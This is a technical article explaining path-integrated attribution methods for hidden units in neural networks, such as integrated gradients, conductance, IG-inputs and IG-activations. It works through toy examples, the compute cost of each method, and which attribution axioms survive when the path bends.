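# Path-integrated attribution in activation space: how the baseline and the path shape the result

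## What does it mean to attribute an output along a path of activations?

Path-integrated attribution methods divide the credit for a neural network's output among the units inside it. They move the network in small steps from a reference state to the state it reached on some input, and record how much each unit contributed to the change in output along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, integrated gradients (IG), and used it to score inputs such as pixels and words. Economists had already used the same integral to split the cost of a shared project among its participants. They called it the Aumann-Shapley method, after a 1974 book on game theory.

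Researchers apply the same integral to hidden units to learn how a network works, not only which pixels it responded to. For example, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses it to help identify the few neurons behind a grammatical behaviour in Pythia-1b, a small open language model.

### Cutting the network in two

A network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and the number that a unit produces on a given input is its activation. Cut the network after one layer and it falls into two functions:

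$$F(x) = G(H(x))$$

Here $H$ maps the input $x$ to the layer's activations $h = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$, and $G$ maps those activations to the output. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, call this division of the network a slice. The list $h$ is a point in the layer's $n$-dimensional activation space, which contains every conceivable state of the layer, including many that no real input produces.

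The output is a function $G$ of a layer's activations alone only if everything that reaches the output passes through that layer. Researchers often study a smaller piece, such as one attention head (a component that moves information between words) or the activation at a single word. $G$ then also depends on the rest of the run, so researchers usually hold the rest of the context and computation fixed. Zhang and Wang (2026) state this convention explicitly in *When Attribution Patching Lies*.

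$G$ must also return a single number, the output metric. A simple choice is a logit, the raw score that a network gives to one class or one possible next word before it converts scores into probabilities. Another is the difference between two logits, which is used to explain why the network favors one answer over another. Leino and colleagues studied why an image classifier favored "sports car" over "convertible", and found that the most influential unit responded to the part of the picture with the car's hard top.

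The choice of output metric matters. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A probability therefore adds its own flat and steep stretches to those the network produces. When metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most, but warn that it can rise merely because the wrong answer's logit fell.

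### Where a single gradient goes wrong

The obvious way to score a unit is by the partial derivative $\partial G/\partial h_i$, the rate at which the output metric $G$ changes with the unit's activation $h_i$. The gradient contains these rates for all units, and computing it takes only one backward pass through the network. In a linear network, the gradient would be enough, because multiplying each rate by the change in that unit's activation gives products that sum exactly to the change in output.

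Real networks have regions where the output is flat. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives a toy example with one hidden unit, $y = 2x$, and an output capped at 1, $z = \min(y, 1)$. (The paper prints "max", but the saturation it describes needs "min".) When the input changes from 0 to 1, the hidden unit goes from 0 to 2 and the output goes from 0 to 1. The hidden unit is the only one in its layer, so it accounts for the entire change in the output. But the output is flat at $y = 2$, so the gradient there is 0, and any score that multiplies this gradient by something is also 0.

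Gradient times movement can also overestimate the change in output. Suppose the output is $\max(y - 1, 0)$, which stays at 0 until $y$ passes 1, and $y$ rises from 0 to 1.1. The output rises by 0.1, but the gradient at the end is 1, so gradient times movement gives 1.1, eleven times the actual change.

In both cases the gradient correctly describes the network very close to one point, and the error comes from applying it over a long distance. Computing the gradient at many points along the path corrects this.

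### Baseline, path and score

The baseline is the reference activation $h'$ where the path starts and against which the method measures the change. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate it by noting that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For an image network, they suggest a black image as the baseline input. Inside a network, the baseline may be the activation that a black image or a contrasting sentence produces, or a vector that the researcher chooses, such as all zeros.

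It also requires a route. A path is a continuous curve $\gamma(t)$ through activation space, made of smooth pieces, that starts at the baseline when $t = 0$ and ends at the actual activation when $t = 1$. The score of unit $i$ along that path is

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_i}(\gamma(t)) \; \frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt} \, dt$$

The left-hand factor is the sensitivity of the output to unit $i$ at the current point of the path, and the right-hand factor is the rate at which that unit's activation is changing there. A unit receives credit only while its activation is changing and the output is sensitive to it. If the output falls as the unit's activation rises, the credit is negative.

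In the capped example, the path runs along only one dimension. If $y$ increases from 0 to 2 at a constant speed of 2, the sensitivity is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, so the integral is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. This correctly credits the unit with the whole change in output.

With more units there are many possible curves between the same two points. IG takes the straight line. Every unit then moves at constant speed, and the speed comes out of the integral:

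$$A_i = (h_i - h'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_i}\bigl(h' + t(h - h')\bigr)\,dt$$

So a unit's score is the total change in its activation along the line times the average gradient of the output with respect to that activation. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) observe that the general formula works just as well on any intermediate layer as on the network's input. Some hidden-layer methods use a straight line in activation space, while others, such as Dhamdhere and colleagues' conductance, use a straight line in input space and integrate along whatever path the layer's activations take as a result.

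### Why the scores add up

The scores of all the units in a layer sum to the change in output between baseline and actual activation. This property is completeness, one of several axioms that people have proposed for attribution methods, and it takes two lines to derive. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}G(\gamma(t)) = \sum_i \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_i}(\gamma(t)) \; \frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}$$

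The terms on the right are exactly the things that the scores integrate. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$\sum_i A_i = G(\gamma(1)) - G(\gamma(0)) = G(h) - G(h')$$

This is the fundamental theorem for line integrals, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) cites for the same purpose. The total depends only on the endpoints of the path, so a straight line and a curve between the same endpoints give the same total, though they can divide it differently among the units.

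If the baseline activation comes from a baseline input $x'$, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the network's outputs on two actual inputs. If the researcher sets the baseline by hand, $G(h')$ may be an output that no input would produce. The attributions still sum to the change in output, but that change is measured from a state the network may never occupy.

The derivation assumes that the gradient exists along the path. Many networks contain ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so they have a kink at zero. Crossing a kink at isolated points does not affect the integral, so Sundararajan and colleagues require only that the function be differentiable almost everywhere. Strictly, this condition is too weak. For example, $\max(h_1, h_2)$ satisfies it, but on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the two values tie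 at every point, and the partial derivatives do not exist at a tie. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) raises this problem for networks built from ReLU and max functions, and Lundstrom and colleagues apply the condition to the points of the path instead. Exact ties along a whole path should be rare in a trained network, though a baseline of identical values makes them more likely.

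### What the computer evaluates

No one solves these integrals by hand for a real network. A program picks $m + 1$ points along the path, at $t_0 = 0, t_1, \dots, t_m = 1$, and adds up gradient times step:

$$A_i \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_i}(\gamma(t_k)) \; \bigl[\gamma_i(t_k) - \gamma_i(t_{k-1})\bigr]$$

Each step requires one gradient computation, which yields the terms for every unit in the layer at once. In the capped example, a single step uses only the gradient at the far end of the path, so it gives the same useless score of 0 as before. Five equal steps use the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, and each step has length 0.4, so the score is 0.8. The score is 0.96 with 25 steps and 0.99 with 101.

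The number of steps needed depends on how sharply the output curves along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was so nonlinear. For attributions to the input words of newer language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for a Qwen model. The Pythia study used only eight. It moved the activations of the MLP neurons (the units in the layers between attention layers) from their values on a contrasting sentence to their actual values, with all other activations held fixed. All 18 neurons in the study's final circuit were among the 35 with the highest scores. Eight steps may well be too few for accurate scores but still enough for a usable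 ranking.

By completeness, the computed scores should sum to the true difference in output. If they don't, the calculation needs more steps. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that for IG, the gap between the sum and the true difference exactly equals the numerical error of the summed integral.

But it measures only the error of the sum, and errors in individual scores can cancel. If one unit's score is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, the total is still correct. Individual scores therefore need checking too, as *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) does for chains of units in an image model. In that study, the total was off by less than 1% of the output difference even at the smallest number of steps. Individual scores have no known true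 values, so the study used their values at 512 steps as the reference. At 64 steps, the typical deviation from that reference was at most a hundredth of a typical score.

### Changing an activation directly

All of this estimates a unit's contribution from gradients. One can also interfere with the network and look at what happens.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had on a different run and measures the change in output. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one activation with its saved value, and checks whether the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". If the original activation is $a$ and the replacement is $a + \delta$, the effect is $G(a + \delta) - G(a)$.

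Ablation replaces the activation with something uninformative, usually zero or the average over a dataset. It is less selective than patching between two similar sentences, which changes only what differs between them. The activation at "Colosseum" may encode the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that a place name should follow, and ablation removes all three. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, which has no special meaning for most units.

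Patching gives the true effect of the change it makes, but it needs a separate run for every component. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced a shortcut that estimates the effect as the gradient at $a$ times $\delta$, using two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 when scoring each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

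The shortcut, attribution patching, relies on a single gradient again and so has the same faults. In the capped network, patching a 0 into the run where $y = 2$ lowers the output by 1, but attribution patching predicts no change. Patching a 2 into the run where $y = 0$ raises the output by 1, but the predicted increase is 2. The path integral gives the right size in both directions, as completeness guarantees when only one unit changes. When a whole layer changes together, a unit's share of the total can differ from the effect of changing that unit alone.

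### The shape of the activations

The activations a model produces on many inputs do not fill activation space evenly. Representation geometry is the arrangement they form, meaning which ones lie close together and whether they fall along lines, curves or surfaces.

The days of the week are the standard example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B the activations for the seven days lie in order around a circle. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found such a loop in Llama 3.1 8B, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday and Thursday on the far side. They averaged the activations for each day and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. An activation manifold is a curve or surface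 of this kind, near which a model's natural activations for some concept lie. Points far from any activation that real inputs produce are off-manifold.

The researchers interpolated the curve between the days, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that the model treats the days as seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them. The ring still illustrates what choosing a path involves. Suppose Monday's activation is the baseline and Thursday's is the actual one. A curved path can pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, while IG's straight line cuts across the middle. On a perfectly regular ring, the line's halfway point would lie less than a quarter of the radius from the centre, far from every day of the week. The gradients IG collects there would describe how the network responds to a state that no day of the week puts it in.

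## Which routes do the common methods take through a hidden layer?

Methods that score hidden units either change the input, which in turn changes the layer's activations, or set those activations directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare several of these methods and warn that they are not guaranteed to satisfy the axioms of the original IG.

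A small example separates them. Take a network with one input $x$, a layer of two units, and an output that multiplies the two:

$$H(x) = (x, \; x^2), \qquad G(h_1, h_2) = h_1 h_2$$

Products such as $h_1h_2$ are common in language models, where attention multiplies activations by weights that it computes from other activations. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, both units and the output also go from 0 to 1, so there is an output change of 1 to divide between the units. The derivative of $h_1h_2$ with respect to $h_1$ is $h_2$, and the derivative with respect to $h_2$ is $h_1$, so the output's sensitivity to each unit is the current activation of the other.

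### Internal influence

Leino and colleagues score a hidden unit by its average gradient over a probability distribution $P$ of inputs, which the researcher chooses:

$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(H(x)\bigr)\,P(x)\,dx$$

$P$ might cover all images of cats, or a single image, in which case the score is the gradient at that image. It can also be uniform over the straight line between a baseline input and the actual input, which gives something close to IG. In the example, the input is $t$ at time $t$ and the layer is at $(t, t^2)$. The internal influence of $h_1$ is the average of $t^2$, which is 1/3, and that of $h_2$ is the average of $t$, which is 1/2.

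The formula has no factor for how far the unit moved, so the score depends on the unit's scale. If the second unit computes $10x^2$ and the output divides the product by 10, the network computes the same function as before, but the second unit's influence drops from 1/2 to 1/20. The score can also have the opposite sign from the change in the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a network that computes $y = -x$ and then outputs $y$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1, but the internal influence of the only hidden unit is +1.

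Leino and colleagues don't consider this a fault. They distinguish attribution, which divides up an amount of output, from influence, which describes how sensitive the output is to a unit. As a measure of influence, +1 is correct, because raising $y$ does raise the output. They also see no reason to require completeness of an influence measure, and point out that some power indices in game theory, which measure how much each voter matters, lack it too. This seems right for influence, but someone who wants to know how much of an output change passed through a unit needs a formula that includes the unit's movement.

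### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues put it there. They start from IG on the inputs and ask how much of each input's credit flows through a given hidden unit. With $i$ for inputs and $j$ for hidden units, the conductance of unit $j$ is

$$\text{Cond}_j = \sum_i \Delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\,dt$$

Here $\Delta_i = x_i - x'_i$ is the total change in input $i$, and both derivatives refer to the point $x(t) = x' + t(x - x')$ on the straight line between the two inputs.

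This doesn't look like an integral along a path of activations, but Shrikumar and colleagues proved that it is one. On the straight line, input $i$ moves at the constant speed $dx_i/dt = \Delta_i$, so the factor in front of the integral is a speed and can go inside. The sum over inputs can go inside too. Since $\partial G/\partial h_j$ does not depend on $i$, it comes out of the sum:

$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\left[\sum_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{dt}\right]dt$$

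By the chain rule, the bracket is the speed of the hidden unit itself. Writing $\gamma(t) = H(x(t))$ for the state of the layer at time $t$ gives

$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}(\gamma(t))\;\frac{d\gamma_j}{dt}\,dt$$

This is the general path formula, applied to the path the layer's activations take when the input moves in a straight line. Shrikumar and colleagues named it neuron integrated gradients. It satisfies completeness because the formula does so for every path.

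In the example the route is the parabola $(t, t^2)$. The first unit moves at speed 1 and the second at speed $2t$, so their scores are

$$\int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 1\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \int_0^1 t \cdot 2t\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The attributions sum to 1, as they should. The second unit's is larger because that unit changes mostly late in the path, when the first unit is already large.

A straight line of inputs usually becomes a curve in activation space, and the curve can double back. In the first hidden layer of a ReLU network, each unit's input changes at a constant rate, so its activation never reverses direction, though it may stay at zero for part of the path. Units in deeper layers can reverse. For example, as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, a second-layer unit that computes $\max(x, 0) - 2\max(x - \tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$ rises to 1/2 at the midpoint and then falls back to 0. The route is then not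 a monotone path, which is a path where no coordinate changes direction.

If this unit replaces $x^2$ in the example, the output is 0 at both ends. Conductance attributes +1/4 to the first unit and −1/4 to the second, although the second unit's activation is also 0 at both ends. A straight line through activation space would keep that activation at 0 and give both units an attribution of 0.

Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply IG inside a network, and regret that recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution leave it out. One formula in their appendix shows the layer itself moving in a straight line, but the sum below it uses the correct route. Conductance is still used elsewhere. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, use neuron integrated gradients to find the most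 important attention heads and neurons in models that judge how well a passage answers a search query. They considered patching too hard to scale to their three models and many datasets.

### IG-inputs

Much of the recent work on language models uses a method closely related to conductance. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses it to find circuits, small parts of a model that reproduce its behaviour on a task. The method scores edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another. Attribution patching does this with a single gradient, which the paper replaces with an average over several blends of the actual sentence and a contrasting one. It blends the sentences' embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts words, because words such as "keys" and "key" can't be blended directly.

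They called the method EAP-IG, and Arora and colleagues call it IG-inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version that scores components instead of edges. For a single unit it is

$$\text{IGinp}_j = (h_j - h'_j)\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(H(x^{(k)})\bigr), \qquad x^{(k)} = x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')$$

An edge's score is the change in the sending component's output multiplied by the average gradient at the receiving component's input. (Hanna and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and use a loss in place of the metric, but the two sign changes cancel.) The blend covers the whole sentence at once. For example, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which applies the method to reasoning models, moves every token embedding together, usually in five to eight steps.

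The gradients come from the same curved route as in conductance, but their average is multiplied by the unit's total change, as if the unit had moved at constant speed. In the example, the average gradients are 1/3 and 1/2 and both units change by 1, so the scores are 1/3 and 1/2, which sum to 5/6. Completeness fails, so the scores cannot be a path integral along any route between the same endpoints.

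A short calculation shows what is missing. Write $g(t)$ for the output's sensitivity to a unit and $v(t)$ for the unit's speed, both on the layer's curved route. Conductance is the average of the product $gv$ over the path. With enough steps, IG-inputs is the average of $g$ times the average of $v$. The difference between them is, by definition, a covariance:

$$\text{Cond}_j - \text{IGinp}_j = \text{Cov}(g, v)$$

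So IG-inputs gives too little credit to a unit that moves fastest where the output is most sensitive to it, and too much to one that moves fastest where the output is flat. In the example, the first unit has constant speed and its score is correct. The second has $g = t$ and $v = 2t$, whose covariance is 1/6, the amount missing from its score.

Arora and colleagues describe IG-inputs as conductance with a misspecified path integral, but a reasonable approximation to it when the unit's activation changes at a nearly constant rate. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) takes a more positive view and attributes the method's success to this relationship. It treats IG-inputs as an equally weighted sum of gradients, whereas conductance weights each gradient by how far the unit's activation moved at that step.

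Using few steps can hide the difference between IG-inputs and conductance. With the five steps that Hanna and colleagues use, IG-inputs gives 0.44 and 0.60 in the example. These sum to 1.04, which is close enough to the correct total to look like a rounding error. Conductance computed at the same five points gives 0.44 and 0.76, which sum to 1.20 and look less accurate. With 100 steps, IG-inputs sums to 0.84 and conductance to 1.01, so adding steps brings conductance close to the correct total but moves IG-inputs further from it.

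The result also depends on which points a program samples. The formula above includes the actual input but not the baseline, so with one step it reduces to attribution patching. The version in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* includes the baseline but not the actual input, and in the example its five-step sum is 0.64. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoint of each step, which takes no extra computation and makes the error shrink with the square of the number of steps. Five midpoints give 0.33 and 0.50, which are very close to the limit, but even with accurate integration the sum is still 5/6.

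Averaging over blends also helps when researchers use KL divergence, which measures how far a patched run's predicted probabilities are from the original ones, as the output metric. At the original run this distance is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is also 0 and attribution patching scores every edge at 0. Hanna and colleagues note that the blended inputs do have useful gradients.

### IG-activations

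Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, leave the input alone and move the activations. Their units are mostly features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, ideally ones that people can interpret, plus an error term. Arora and colleagues call the method IG-activations and apply it to ordinary neurons as well. With $N$ steps, the score is

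$$\text{IGact}_j = (h_j - h'_j)\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(h' + \tfrac{k}{N}(h - h')\bigr)$$

Marks and colleagues use ten steps. Their printed sum lacks the factor $1/N$, as do the sums for IG-inputs and IG-activations in the appendix by Arora and colleagues. Using those formulas as printed with ten steps makes the scores ten times too large but doesn't change their order.

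More importantly, the notation doesn't specify whether the other units in the layer move too. Arora and colleagues write the formula for an intervention on one neuron alone, which describes a single-unit path. But they report only ten backward passes, far too few to move thousands of neurons one by one. Marks and colleagues say that they can score any number of units in parallel as long as none of them feeds into another. Hanna and colleagues describe going through the model one sublayer at a time, with a fixed number of forward passes for each, which works only if all the units in a sublayer move together. So in practice IG-activations uses a joint path, and it is ordinary IG with the sublayer in place of the input. Because an autoencoder's features and error term add up to the original activation, moving them all in proportion also moves that activation in a straight line.

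On the joint path in the example, the layer is at $(t, t)$ and each unit's average gradient is 1/2, so each unit scores 1/2 and the scores add up to the correct total of 1. On a single-unit path, the other unit stays at 1, so the gradient is 1 throughout and each unit scores 1. These scores add up to 2, twice the change in output.

Marks and colleagues introduce the formula as an approximation to the effect of patching one unit while the rest of the run starts from its normal values. In the example, setting either unit to 0 removes the whole output, so the true effect has size 1 for each. The single-unit path must give exactly this effect, but the joint path gives half of it. Attribution patching is also exact here, because its gradient at the actual point is 1 for both units and the output is linear in each unit when the other stays fixed, although it was the method that failed in the capped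 network of the previous section. Marks and colleagues found that integration improved their estimates in a real model's earliest layers, so the halving reflects how the method handles products, not how well it works in general.

Other methods use the straight joint path explicitly. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) scales all of a layer's features up together from zero and takes the activation of a single feature in the next layer as the output metric. This measures how strongly one feature acts on another.

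Hanna and colleagues also found a more complicated version in the code of AutoCircuit, a circuit-finding tool by Miller and colleagues. The code blends every component with its baseline value at the same time, so each component receives inputs that are already blended. If three components in a chain each copy their input, and the baseline is 0 and the actual value is 1, the halfway setting gives 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. Deep components therefore stay near the baseline for most of the path and make most of their change near the end.

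### What the routes cost

The table gives the exact scores in the example. The last column counts gradient computations, each a forward and a backward pass, using $n$ steps per path in a model with $L$ sequential sublayers. Most methods also need one or two forward passes to record activations.

| Method | What moves | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient at the actual point × change | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
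| One gradient at the baseline × change | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Internal influence on the input line | Input | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | $n$ |
| Conductance | Input | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | $n$ |
| IG-inputs | Input | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | $n$ |
| IG-activations (joint path) | One sublayer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | $n \times L$ |
| Single-unit path | One unit | 1 | 1 | 2 | $n$ per unit |

Moving the input takes little compute because it moves every layer at once, and one backward pass yields the gradients for all of them. Patching the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small takes one forward pass per edge, while IG-inputs scores them all with five gradient computations. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps and found that anything above two gave similarly good circuits. They suggest that accurate integrals may not matter much for finding circuits, or that a few steps may be enough because two similar sentences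 lie much closer together than a photograph and a black image.

IG-activations needs a separate interpolation for each sublayer, because changing an early sublayer's activations changes all later ones. According to Hanna and colleagues, Marks and colleagues treat the embeddings as one group and split each layer into three. That makes 19 groups for the six-layer Pythia-70M, and 190 gradient computations at ten steps per group.

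Conductance needs the same runs as IG-inputs and only has to keep each unit's activation from one step to the next, so IG-inputs saves almost nothing by using the wrong speeds. Conductance had a reputation for being slow. Dhamdhere and colleagues computed it from their original definition, had to write custom gradient operations, and limited one of their experiments to 100 images. The proof by Shrikumar and colleagues removed the sum over inputs, so special code was no longer needed. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, their implementation still took 564 seconds with ten steps, compared with 14 seconds for a single gradient, but they blamed this partly on poor batching. Splitting a hidden unit's score among the individual inputs still takes a lot of computation. According to *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), the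 naive method needs a backward pass for every hidden unit at every step.

Someone who only wants the score has no reason to integrate along a single-unit path, because patching the unit gives the same number with one forward pass and no gradients.

Sometimes a shortcut gives the straight-line answer without integration. Hanna and colleagues tested a simple average of the gradients at the two ends, which in the example gives 1/2 and 1/2, the same as the joint path. Arora and colleagues prefer RelP, which treats most of a model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. Without the halving, gradient times activation counts a product twice, which is why the table's first row sums to 2. With the halving, RelP also gives 1/2 and 1/2, from one backward pass. It matches the straight-line answer exactly here because the example starts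 from zero and its output is a pure product, so the gradient grows in proportion to the distance along the line and its average is half its final value.

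## Which guarantees survive when the path bends?

Conductance and IG are both path integrals, yet in the example above they divide the same output change differently. The usual argument for IG's straight line comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that a short list of axioms makes IG the natural choice. These axioms are properties that any reasonable set of scores should have. Later papers found gaps in the argument and, in repairing them, showed which axioms hold on every path and which depend on the path's shape.

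| Axiom | Requirement | Example | Paths that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores sum to the change in output | The output rises from −1 to 1, so the scores sum to 2 | All |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of outputs are the weighted sum of the scores | A unit's score for a logit difference is its score for one logit minus its score for the other | All, if the path does not depend on $G$ |
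| Dummy, or sensitivity(b) | A unit that never affects the output scores 0 | If $G = h_1$, then $h_2$ scores 0 | All |
| Implementation invariance | Two formulas for the same function give the same scores | $(h_1 + h_2)^2$ and $h_1^2 + 2h_1h_2 + h_2^2$ | All |
| Sensitivity(a) | If the endpoints differ in one unit only and the output changes, that unit's score is not 0 | The only hidden unit in the capped network cannot score 0 | Monotone paths |
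| Non-decreasing positivity | If the output never falls as units move towards their actual values, no score is negative | If $G = h_1h_2$ and both units rise from 0, neither score is below 0 | Monotone paths |
| Symmetry | Units that $G$ treats alike score the same if they start equal and end equal | If $G = h_1h_2$ and both units go from 0 to 1, they score the same | The straight line and some bent paths |
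| Affine scale invariance | Changing a unit's scale or zero point, and adjusting $G$ to match, leaves the scores unchanged | Switching an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius | The straight line and some bent paths |

The first four guarantees depend little on the path. A dummy unit has a derivative of 0 everywhere, so its integral is 0 along any path. Linearity holds because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, but it can fail if a method uses the gradients of $G$ to choose its path, since two logits may then get different paths. Implementation invariance holds because the integral depends on $G$ only through its derivatives.

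Implementation invariance is a weaker guarantee for hidden units than it seems, because it concerns only $G$, the part of the network after the layer. Conductance also depends on $H$, the part before the layer, which determines the path. If the second unit in the earlier example computed $x$ instead of $x^2$, $G$ and both endpoints would stay the same, but the conductances would change from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/2 and 1/2.

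### A unit that returns to where it started

Sensitivity(a) is easy to break with a curve. Take a layer of two units, with the baseline at $(1, 0)$, the actual activation at $(-1, 0)$ and the output

$$G = -h_1 + \tfrac{4}{\pi}h_1h_2$$

The output rises from −1 to 1, and only $h_1$ differs between the two endpoints. On the straight line, $h_2$ stays at 0, so $h_1$ receives the entire attribution of 2.

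Now let the path follow the upper half of the unit circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ with $\theta$ going from 0 to $\pi$. The scores are

$$A_1 = \int_0^\pi \left(-1 + \tfrac{4}{\pi}\sin\theta\right)(-\sin\theta)\,d\theta = 2 - 2 = 0$$

$$A_2 = \int_0^\pi \left(\tfrac{4}{\pi}\cos\theta\right)\cos\theta\,d\theta = 2$$

All the credit goes to $h_2$, which is 0 at both ends. Completeness holds because the scores, 0 and 2, sum to the change in output, 2. The dummy axiom doesn't rule this out because $G$ depends on $h_2$. If the coefficient is $8/\pi$ instead of $4/\pi$, the outputs at both ends stay the same, but the scores become −2 and 4.

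Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness implies sensitivity(a) on monotone paths but not on others. On a monotone path, a unit with the same value at both ends cannot move, because it would have to reverse to get back. It therefore scores 0, and if only one unit differs between the ends, that unit gets the whole change in the output. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) states that replacing the straight line with an arbitrary path keeps all of IG's axioms, including sensitivity, except possibly symmetry, but the half circle is a counterexample for sensitivity.

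Paths that follow a model's own curved representations are seldom monotone. On a perfect circle in a layer of many units, each unit's activation is a sine wave in the angle, so it reverses once every half turn. Going from Monday to Thursday around a regular ring of weekdays covers three sevenths of a full turn, or six sevenths of a half turn, so about six in seven units reverse on the way if their turning points are evenly spaced around the ring. Conductance can also take non-monotone routes, as the previous section showed. Sensitivity(a) rarely applies in a real layer, because nearly every unit changes, but a unit can still receive credit for a movement it later undoes, as in the half-circle example.

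### A theorem about sharing costs

The claim that only path methods satisfy the basic axioms comes from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, several customers each demand some amount of a service, and a method divides the total cost among them. Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that additive methods are sums of path methods. As Lundstrom and colleagues state the result, a cost-sharing method satisfies the completeness, linearity and dummy axioms exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods.

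The theorem has to allow averages, because an average of methods that satisfy these axioms also satisfies them. The best-known example is the Shapley value, which switches the units from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each unit causes. Each order is a staircase-shaped path, so with $n$ units the average is over $n!$ paths.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the theorem to neural networks. They claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They did not prove the first claim, and only remarked that cost sharing is the same problem with the baseline fixed at zero.

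Lundstrom and colleagues found that attributing a network's output is not quite the same problem as sharing a cost. Friedman's theorem assumes that more demand never lowers the cost, and it covers only methods whose shares are never negative. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attributions must be able to take negative values, which allows the non-monotone paths that the theorem excludes. Their counterexample uses $G = h_1h_2$ and goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The first unit rises while the second is at 1, and the second falls while the first is at 1, so the scores are 1 and −1. Any monotone path between the same endpoints would keep $h_2$ at 0 and give both units a score of 0, as would any average of monotone paths. The non-monotone path still satisfies all four axioms.

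Longer detours distort the scores more. Let $G = h_1h_2$ again, and let the path go clockwise around the unit square $n$ times before taking the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Each lap adds 1 to the first score and subtracts 1 from the second. After ten laps the scores are 10.5 and −9.5, which still sum to 1. So the axioms that hold on every path place no limit on the individual scores. Adding affine scale invariance does not fix this. Another looping path in the same paper also satisfies that axiom and divides the output of $h_1h_2^2$ into −2/3 and 5/3.

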